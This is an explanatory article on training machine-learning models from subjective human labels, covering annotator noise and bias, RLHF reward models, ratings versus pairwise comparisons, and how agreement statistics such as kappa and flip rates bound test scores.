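# Learning from subjective human annotations: noisy and biased labels, and the training methods that cope with them

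## What subjective labels are and how models are trained on them

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that people have already labelled. A subjective label records a person's judgement or behaviour, and nobody can check it against an independent fact. For example, an annotator (a person who supplies labels) might report that one summary of a news article is better than another, or that a moment in a video game felt tense. We can only compare such a label with other people's judgements. The label "dog" on a photograph is not subjective, because someone else can check it by enlarging the picture or asking the photographer.

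The line between objective and subjective tasks is not sharp. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) counts object recognition among the tasks where it is reasonable to assume one true label, and toxic language detection among those where several readings can each be coherent. Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, falls somewhere between. Researchers once thought of it as objective, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points to systematic disagreement among its annotators.

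Subjective labels come in three main forms. A rating places a single item on a scale, as when a player gives a moment of a game 4 out of 5 for tension. A comparison records which of two items a person judged better, and the two items and that choice form a preference pair. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, which a model then imitates. For example, a lawyer writes the reply that a chatbot should have given to a question about a lease. Demonstrations are also subjective, though less obviously than ratings, because another lawyer would have written a different reply and often no test could settle which was right.

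People collect these labels because many goals are easy to judge but hard to write as a formula. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a backflip as an example. Hardly anyone could define a good one mathematically, but most people who watch two attempts can say which they prefer.

### How a model learns from a label

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss is a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small.

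A toy model with one parameter, w, predicts how highly people will rate a summary by multiplying w by the number of the article's main points that the summary covers. If w = 0.5 and a summary covers four points, the model predicts a rating of 2. If an annotator gave that summary a 4, the squared error, a common choice of loss, is (2 − 4)² = 4.

The gradient is the slope of the loss: it gives the direction in which the loss rises as the parameters change, and how steeply. Here it is −16, which means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameter. With a multiple (the learning rate) of 0.01, w moves from 0.5 to 0.66, the prediction moves from 2 to 2.64, and the loss falls from 4 to about 1.85. For a model with many parameters θ, a loss L and a learning rate η, the same step reads

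θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and training repeats it many thousands of times. Computing the gradient over millions of labels at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent computes it on a small random batch of examples instead. Each step is then only roughly right, but the sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the annotator meant. If she had meant to give the summary a 2 but pressed the wrong key, the gradient would still be −16, and the step would move the model away from a correct prediction.

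A model's loss can be pictured as a surface called the loss landscape. For a model with two parameters, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there. Gradient descent moves downhill using only the slope at the current point, so it can settle in a low point that is not the lowest. The loss depends on the labels, so changing enough of them moves the low points. The 2022 paper that introduced RankNEAT, a method of training networks by simulated evolution, made the stronger claim that subjective labels can make the landscape deceptive, meaning that local improvement leads away from the best solution.

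The goal of training is a model that works on new data, and a low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee this. A large network can reach a low loss by memorization, fitting individual labels, including mistaken ones, without learning a rule that carries over to new data. Such a model overfits, meaning it does well on the examples it trained on and worse on others. To detect overfitting, developers set aside some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, and use them only to measure the finished model.

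### Random error, shared bias and legitimate disagreement

Machine-learning research has commonly treated all disagreement between annotators as noise, a practice Chew and colleagues criticise. The word "noise" covers three things that call for different treatment. Random error consists of slips and inconsistency that average out over many labels. A shared bias is a tendency common to the annotators, such as favouring longer answers, and it does not average out. Legitimate disagreement occurs when annotators correctly report judgements that differ. Language-processing researchers call this human label variation, a term from Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) count differing labels as variation if the reasons for them are valid, and count labels given for invalid reasons as errors.

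An invented example shows all three. A user asks a chatbot how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting. Answer A gives a sound method in three sentences. Answer B gives the same method over a page and a half, with headings and a lot of repetition. Five annotators say which answer is more helpful.

| Annotator | Recorded choice | Choice after a careful second reading | Reason for the recorded choice |
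|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Wants steps to follow at the sink |
| 2 | B | B | Thinks a beginner needs everything spelled out |
| 3 | B | A | Pressed the wrong button late in a shift |
| 4 | B | A | Skimmed both and took length for thoroughness |
| 5 | B | A | Skimmed both and took length for thoroughness |

Annotators 1 and 2 disagree legitimately, annotator 3 made a random error, and annotators 4 and 5 share a bias. The recorded vote is four to one for B, although four of the five would choose A on reflection. A developer who keeps only the majority vote trains the model on the wrong answer and has no sign of the mistake.

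Collecting more labels would correct only the slips. Suppose that four people in five favour A on reflection and that one recorded choice in ten is an accidental reversal. The share of recorded choices for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so A still wins with enough votes. More labels would not remove the bias. If two in every five annotators choose B only because they mistake its length for thoroughness, hiring a thousand more from the same pool would not change that proportion, and B would win by three to two even if nobody slipped. More labels would measure legitimate disagreement more precisely, but there is no reason to expect them to reduce it.

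Shared bias is also the hardest of the three to notice, because it produces agreement, as with annotators 4 and 5, who agree perfectly. A held-out test set labelled by the same pool of annotators won't reveal it, since a model that has learned to favour length will still score well. The statistical model that Chew and colleagues propose splits a label into the item's commonly accepted meaning, the annotator's own interpretation, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits, and temporary lapses such as those due to fatigue. It has no separate term for a habit that every annotator shares, so such a habit would be counted as part of the item's meaning or difficulty. One such habit, reported in the literature that Xu and colleagues review, is a tendency to favour the more assertive or rhetorically striking answer when comparing two.

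The example is easy to sort because the table includes a second reading, which few real datasets have. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built a dataset that includes one. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and explained each label. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably an error. The method is good at catching slips, but an annotator who sincerely mistakes length for quality may endorse the same choice twice.

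Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the apparent source of error depended on how they defined an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus label, errors varied mostly by item, with a standard deviation (on the log-odds scale) of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators. Four annotators are too few to estimate precisely how much annotators in general differ, but the reversal is large. An error rate for subjective labels therefore has little meaning without a definition of error.

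Legitimate disagreement appears to be common in chatbot training data. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely annotation error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted samples of such cases by hand, found that annotators disagreed about how an answer should be organised, matters of personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. Sorting cases this way requires judgement, so the proportions are approximate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also lists ambiguous material and badly framed tasks among the causes of disagreement, so not all of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between people.

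### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known procedure for training on subjective labels, and OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is its standard example. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. People write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good reply, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several replies to each prompt in a new set, and annotators compare the replies. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score, which should tend to be higher for the replies annotators prefer. This training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores. Finally, the language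 model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning uses gradient steps to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its state at the start of this stage.

Ratings can also be used to train the reward model. HelpSteer2 contains scores from several annotators for each reply, though its first release included only the averages. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

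Developers use a reward model because paying people to rate every reply that the language model writes during training would be too expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the reward model as a way to need human input less often. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new judgements on the improved model's replies and refitting the reward model to them.

Because a limited set of judgements steers a very large number of replies, a bias in those judgements can spread widely. If the pan example is typical of its dataset, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then lengthens answers even on subjects that no annotator saw. The general problem is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality has stopped improving. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) traces it to imperfections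 in the reward model.

### Human judgement beside automatic checks

Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. A program can check the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, or an AI judge can mark it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The choice depends largely on the task. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reserves automatic checks for tasks with a definite correct answer and leaves matters such as creativity to human feedback, AI annotations or learned preference models.

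The training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, suggests why automatic checks have not replaced demonstrations and preferences. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, purely on rule-based rewards. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), that version wrote poorly and mixed languages within its answers, and DeepSeek added later stages based on demonstrations and preferences for the full model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar combination in a newer model, which uses rule-based checkers for code and logic and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that no program can verify.

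However, a preference pair doesn't have to come from a person. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains its reward model on synthetic judgements. Human judgement can also be used indirectly, through rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has an AI model draft several rubrics for each preference pair, then checks whether a rubric supports the recorded choice. If that choice was a mistake, a rubric that justifies it can still pass the check.

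Some frontier models are still trained on direct human comparisons. Anthropic pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training material. The system card describes the aim of this later training as behaviour in line with a written constitution, so the workers' choices are one of several influences on the model.

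The kind of judgement that companies buy has changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer hired through Mercor, a firm that sells training data. She and several hundred others invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. According to the feature, no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to construct one. Mercor claims that about 30,000 of these professionals work on its platform each week, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour.

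Expert annotators still face the ordinary sources of error. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that assignments that ran over went unpaid. This is one person's account, but such a rule gives even a careful expert a reason to skim.

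## What to ask annotators: ratings or comparisons

Ratings seem to contain more information than comparisons, because they also show how far apart two items are and whether either is good. The argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently, so a score partly reflects the annotator's habits.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose that annotator j gives item i the rating

r(j, i) = b(j) + s(j) × q(i) + e(j, i)

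Here q(i) is the quality that people perceive in the item. The offset b(j) is how generous the annotator is overall, the scale s(j) is how widely she spreads her ratings, and e(j, i) is random error. If she rates both A and B, the difference between her ratings is

r(j, A) − r(j, B) = s(j) × [q(A) − q(B)] + [e(j, A) − e(j, B)]

The offset cancels, and the remaining scale is positive, so it can't change which item comes out ahead. Apart from error, a harsh annotator and a generous one therefore put A and B in the same order.

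For example, one annotator would rate item A 5 and item B 4, and another would rate A 3 and B 2. Both prefer A, and if both rate both items, A averages 4 and B averages 3. In a large dataset, though, most annotators see only a few of the items. If only the first annotator rates B and only the second rates A, B gets a 4 and A gets a 3, so B ranks higher even though both annotators prefer A.

Subtracting each annotator's average rating also removes the offset, but only if she has rated enough items and those items are, on average, about as good as the ones others rated. Neither method removes random error. If the two errors are independent and equally variable, their difference has twice the variance of one error. Neither method removes a shared bias either, because it is part of the perceived quality q. The formula leaves out legitimate disagreement, since it assumes everyone perceives the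 same quality.

Differences in offset and scale can be large even among experts. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate paintings from 1 to 5, after showing them reference paintings for the score levels. Individual specialists' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Three panels rated different sets of paintings, so some of this spread may reflect the paintings.

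### The ordinal theory of emotion

The formula also assumes that an annotator's offset stays fixed. In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso give reasons to doubt this for emotions. They draw on the psychologist Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people experience a stimulus relative to a default level set by earlier stimuli. A scene in a horror game might feel mild after a chase and alarming after a quiet walk. They also cite research on anchoring, in which people judge what comes next against a reference point set by the context.

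On this view, emotion labels are ordinal, meaning that their order carries information but the distances between them may not. The step from 2 to 3 may differ from the step from 4 to 5, and a 3 early in a session may not mean the same as a 3 an hour later. Annotators will use some reference point anyway, so Yannakakis and colleagues prefer to choose it for them by showing a second item.

One series of studies in their review tested this directly. People reported the intensity of emotions either as numbers or through graded comparisons, in which they said which of two cases was stronger and by how much. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.98 for the comparisons and 0.82 to 0.87 for the numbers, where 1 is perfect. The scales reconstructed from the comparisons also passed tests of whether their distances were meaningful. Yannakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in reporting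 the experience, not in the experience itself. This is a weaker claim than that emotions are ordinal by nature, but it is enough to justify asking for comparisons.

In another study covered by the review, annotators continuously traced how pleasant or unpleasant a recorded person's emotion was. They agreed well on the average level (0.92) but poorly on the size of the rises (0.49). This seems to conflict with the idea that changes are easier to report than levels, but annotators may still have agreed on when the emotion rose and disagreed only about how much.

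### Ranking against classification

Emotion-recognition researchers have often divided ratings into classes, such as low and high arousal, and trained a classifier on them. Martínez, Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Don't Classify Ratings of Affect; Rank them!*, compared this practice with ranking. They trained neural networks on the same ratings, either split into two classes or converted into pairs of items that one annotator had rated differently in one session. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each network reproduced the order of held-out ratings. Ties aside, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

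| Dataset | Ratings | Tau after training on classes | Tau after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 200 items, 20 simulated annotators, 10-point scale | Above 0.8 for only two of nine ways to split the scale | Up to 0.9 for most models |
| Maze-Ball | 36 players rated eight versions of a game for seven mental states, 5-point scale | Above 0.2 only for frustration and fun | Above 0.3 for most frustration and fun models |
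| SAL | 739 one-second speech clips rated for arousal and valence, from −1 to 1 | Never above 0.1 | Mostly similar to classification |

The synthetic data show why training on classes can work badly. If ratings of 6 and 10 both fall in the "high" class, a classifier learns nothing about the difference between them. The networks trained on classes learned something close to a step function, while those trained on pairs recovered the smooth function that had generated the ratings. The worst network trained on pairs had a squared deviation of 0.013 from that function, compared with 0.036 for the best classifier.

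However, Martínez and colleagues had given each simulated annotator a random offset. Comparing pairs within one annotator cancels that offset, so ranking was likely to do better on these data. The Maze-Ball result is better evidence, and there ranking helped with frustration, fun and, more weakly, excitement, but not with the other four states. Neither method learned much from SAL.

The study also left out regression, which predicts the rating itself, because the researchers considered it unsound for ordinal data. It therefore shows what is lost by reducing ratings to two classes, but not whether pairs are better than numerical ratings. It also does not test the effect of asking people for comparisons, since every label started as a rating.

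A later replication had mixed results. *A Study on Affect Model Validity* (Melhart, Sfikas and colleagues, 2018) predicted the arousal of people watching short videos from their heart rate and skin conductance. On the DEAP dataset, the average tau was 0.17 to 0.19 for ranking and 0.14 to 0.15 for classification. On AMIGOS, it was 0.10 to 0.13 for ranking and 0.13 to 0.15 for classification. Each dataset's tau was calculated on a single held-out person, so these small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

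### Turning ratings into pairs

Many existing datasets contain only ratings, and a simple rule converts them. For two items that the same annotator rated in the same session, the rule records a preference for A over B if

r(j, A) − r(j, B) ≥ d

where d is a minimum difference above zero. It discards pairs that fall short of d. Martínez and colleagues also limit how far apart in the session the two ratings may be, because the annotator's reference point may drift.

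They give an example with four consecutive arousal ratings: A −0.1, B 0.3, C 0.4 and D 0.0. Comparing only neighbours, with a minimum difference d of 0.1, gives three pairs: B over A, C over B, and C over D. Raising d to 0.3 removes C over B. Comparing any two of the four items gives six pairs at d = 0.1 and four at d = 0.3.

A higher threshold removes many of the pairs most likely to be in the wrong order, because those pairs tend to have small recorded differences. If each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, two items whose error-free ratings differ by 0.1 will come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for items that differ by 0.4.

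Dropping pairs whose ratings differ by less than d leaves less training data, and the dropped pairs would have taught the model fine distinctions. A fixed threshold also makes the data depend again on how each annotator uses the scale, which comparisons had avoided. An annotator who spreads her ratings half as widely as a colleague must perceive twice the difference between two items before her pair is kept, so annotators who use a narrow range contribute fewer pairs. Setting d as a fraction of each annotator's range would reduce this problem.

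There is little evidence on where to set the threshold. Melhart and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 9. On DEAP, it cut the pairs from 842 to 760 and raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, but on AMIGOS, it cut the pairs from 509 to 475 and accuracy fell from 74% to 70%. The threshold also removed close pairs from the test folds, so accuracy with and without it is hard to compare. Tau, which they calculated on unconverted ratings, rose slightly on both datasets. Martínez and colleagues varied their threshold, d, only on SAL, where nothing worked. The RankNEAT experiments also tried several thresholds.

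If a rating scale is too coarse to record a preference, no threshold can recover it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate two chatbot answers and then compare them. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, reward models trained on pairs converted from ratings performed relatively poorly.

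### Objections to comparisons

A comparison records which answer an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the best model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while another polishes the wording of two other answers. The first model wins one comparison and the second wins two. The results would be the same if the medical correction were trivial and the wording vital, so an algorithm given only these results must pick the wrong model in one of the two cases.

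Yannakakis and colleagues reply that intensity is not lost if the items to compare are well chosen, because a model trained on rankings outputs a numerical score. This works best when chains of comparisons link all the items. Chatbot data usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the choices don't show how an improvement on one prompt weighs against an improvement on another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose the winner. Almost everyone will reject both an obvious misspelling and dangerous medical advice, so the model can treat the two errors as similar in size.

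Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The annotators estimated that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, although the second model's training data contained no amounts. Asking about a pair still cancels each annotator's offset but not her scale, so the method divides each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

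Comparisons can also force a choice between equals. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to make annotators look harder for differences. They then discarded the 22% of pairs whose average preference was about zero because annotators disagreed. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), which also allowed no overall tie between two speech clips, three raters split two to one on 156 of 292 English–Spanish test comparisons (53%). If all three had guessed every time, about three-quarters would have split this way. With only one rater per pair, a guess would look just like a real preference.

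Annotators who can call a tie don't have to guess. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) goes further and lets raters choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad". But annotators differ in how readily they call a tie, which brings back some of the personal variation that comparisons were meant to remove. Among the painting specialists, the tie rate ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

Comparisons may be intransitive, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. In the painting study, however, cycles made up only 0.10% to 4.47% of each specialist's triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Groups can produce cycles even when every member is consistent. If three people rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Averaged ratings never form a cycle, but averaging hides the disagreement between annotators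 that can cause one.

Seeing two items together may also lead annotators to exaggerate small differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons amplified unimportant differences in tone or style, but its judges were language models, and people may behave differently.

### When the two formats contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings and comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers, and the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of them. Most of the mismatches were ties in one format but not in the other. In 14.2% of all pairs, the answer with the higher rating lost the comparison.

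Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. In the same study, one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The same scoring raises the match between ratings and comparisons from 40.6% to about 63%.

The format still affected the evaluation of finished models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over the starting model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model gained 5. A developer who trains and tests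 with the same format may therefore overestimate the benefit.

The painting study is a closer test because the same specialists rated and compared the same paintings. They gave 3,750 ratings and, after a two-day break, 45,900 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 12 of 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic criterion, though the specialists already knew the paintings from rating them.

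This modest gain required about 108 expert-hours of comparisons, while the ratings took about 7. One specialist's comparisons, which took about 7 hours on average, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparison ranking. Ratings from three specialists took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's rating order. These correlations are with different rankings, but they suggest that when expert time is scarce, adding raters may be better than switching to comparisons.

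### Choosing a format

Comparisons are better than ratings when the model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, or when many annotators each label too few items to estimate how high or low each one tends to rate. They can also capture differences too small for a five-point scale. If improvements on different prompts must be weighed against each other, annotators should also say how strong each preference is, since some training losses can use this information.

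Ratings are better when the absolute level matters, such as when deciding whether an answer is good enough to show to a user. A comparison doesn't measure this, because one of two bad answers still wins. When both answers are bad, a demonstration of a good one might be more useful than a comparison. Ratings also take less work for large collections, because 50 items need 50 ratings from each annotator but have 1,225 possible pairs.

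Ratings and comparisons can work about equally well for training reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on each kind of label for HelpSteer2 and tested how often it picked the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. The model scored 93.0 when trained on helpfulness ratings, 91.5 on plain choices, and 92.7 on choices weighted by strength of preference. Training the ratings model further on the weighted choices raised its score to 93.7. A project with the budget for both formats can have annotators rate each answer before comparing them, as Wang and colleagues did, or add ratings for a few items to set the scale.

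## Measuring the noise in training and test labels

Whichever format a project chooses, some of its labels will be wrong or inconsistent. The number of these labels affects both what a model can learn and what its test score means. Developers can't check subjective labels against the facts, so they have to estimate the error rate from how often annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels.

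### Agreement, chance and self-consistency

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Suppose that two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Annotator 1 chose B | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 33 = 73 pairs, so raw agreement is 73%. They would have agreed on many of these without reading anything. If each chose at random but kept the same overall proportions, both would choose A on 0.55 × 0.52 = 28.6% of pairs and B on 0.45 × 0.48 = 21.6%, which makes 50.2% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

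κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.46

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some labels are missing, and on a rating scale it can give a one-point gap less weight than a four-point gap. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.46.

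The correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. One rejection is too few to show whether they would reject the same pairs, so the low kappa isn't evidence that they were careless. On a question where both answers were common, agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985.

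Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer when she sees the same item again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The groups are small, so the gap could be due to chance, but it would make sense for people to be less consistent when their preference is slight.

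### From agreement to a flip rate

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the one it should record. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators each record the wrong one with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or when both are wrong, which has probability ε². Their agreement, a, is therefore

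a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 0.73, ε is about 0.16. The annotators disagree on 27% of pairs, but each is wrong on about 16%, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. If A and B are equally likely to be the correct label, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals (1 − 2ε)², so a kappa of 0.46 corresponds to about one wrong label in six.

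The formula's most important assumption is that a right answer exists. If two annotators make no mistakes but sincerely differ on 27% of pairs, the formula would still give a flip rate of 0.16. It also assumes that errors are independent. A shared bias makes the estimate too low, and for annotators 4 and 5 in the cast-iron pan example, the estimate would be zero. Finally, the formula assumes that both annotators are equally reliable, but 73% agreement could also come from one annotator who is always right and another who is wrong 27% of the time.

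The same formula works for self-consistency, where the "right answer" need only be the annotator's own settled preference. Annotators who agree with themselves 68% of the time have a flip rate of 0.20. This figure is rough because people may remember their first answer or change their minds. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could also move from a preference to "about the same", which isn't a reversal.

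### The ceiling on test scores

Test labels contain errors too, so a perfect model can't get a perfect score. If 16% of the labels are reversed, a model that always gives the right answer will match only 84% of them. A model that is right with probability p matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If 16% of binary test labels are flipped at random, a perfect model scores 84%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, or about 77%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to a measured gap of 6.8. Noise multiplies every such difference by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the label error rate, so developers need more test data to detect an improvement.

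This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. A model that has learned the annotators' shared bias can score above the estimated ceiling of 84% by repeating their errors. A score above the ceiling may therefore indicate such a bias, or a wrong estimate of ε.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models acting as judges matched human preferences about 70% of the time. If the human labels had a flip rate of 0.16, the models would be right about 79% of the time. The models agreed with each other more often, about 80% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were right, because all three favoured whichever answer came second, even though the order was random.

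If annotators' errors are independent, a perfect model will score higher against their majority vote than against one annotator's labels. With ε = 0.16, the majority of three annotators is wrong about 7% of the time and the majority of five about 3%, so a perfect model would score about 93% or 97%.

### Uniform, annotator-dependent and instance-dependent noise

These calculations treat noise as uniform, meaning every label has the same chance of being wrong. Annotator-dependent noise varies from person to person, for example because some work faster or know less about the subject. Instance-dependent noise varies with the item and is usually higher when two answers are close in quality.

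The difference can be large even when agreement is the same. Suppose 46% of pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and everyone guesses on the other 54%. Two annotators will agree on all the easy pairs and half the others, which again makes 73%. But the average flip rate is now 27%, and a perfect model scores only 73%. Majority votes don't help, because the majority of random guesses is also random. If annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors, 73% agreement is consistent with any average flip rate from 16% to 27%.

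To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to have some of the items labeled many times. With ten annotators and uniform noise at 16%, the annotators would split about eight to two on most pairs. In the mixed case, they would all agree on nearly half the pairs and split close to evenly on most of the rest.

Which items are hard to label may depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate course to rate chatbot answers and also to compare them in pairs. Disagreement over an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement over it in the other. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. However, each item had only two annotators, so the measure of disagreement was very noisy, and this alone would lower the correlation.

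### Agreement in recent preference data

Recent figures for agreement between annotators vary widely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Dsouza and Kovatchev found 59% agreement and a kappa of 0.40 on 720 pairs. In 2022, OpenAI reported about 73% agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT.

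These numbers come from tasks that differ, as do the available answers, so they don't show that annotation is getting worse. Dsouza and Kovatchev let annotators choose neither answer. If that choice counts as a match with any other, agreement rises from 59% to 81%, so annotators chose opposite answers in only 19% of cases. The flip-rate formula doesn't account for ties, so it shouldn't be applied to the 59%.

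Removing disputed items raises measured agreement but does not necessarily improve the labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs on which annotators' scores were furthest apart, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. An increase was almost inevitable because they had removed the largest disagreements.

Sometimes there is good evidence that disagreement between annotators is not random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, they agreed less than chance would predict (alpha = −0.203). The experts disagreed about what an AI system should attempt in such conversations, so a flip rate would be meaningless.

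### Removing inconsistent annotators

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels record no preference. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, one person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

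Their estimate of how common inconsistency is in PRISM is less convincing. They found score differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts, but the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136. In the other 71, the annotator may have thought one reply was better.

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at what happens when inconsistent annotators are removed from PluriHarms. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings of prompts on one theme by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings chosen at random. They treated a lower ratio as a sign of consistency. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. If the ratio does measure unreliability, the unreliable labels don't cancel out in the dataset but lower its average harm rating. Removing the half with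 higher ratios would raise that average by only about half of the 13.2 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the whole gap as the effect of filtering.

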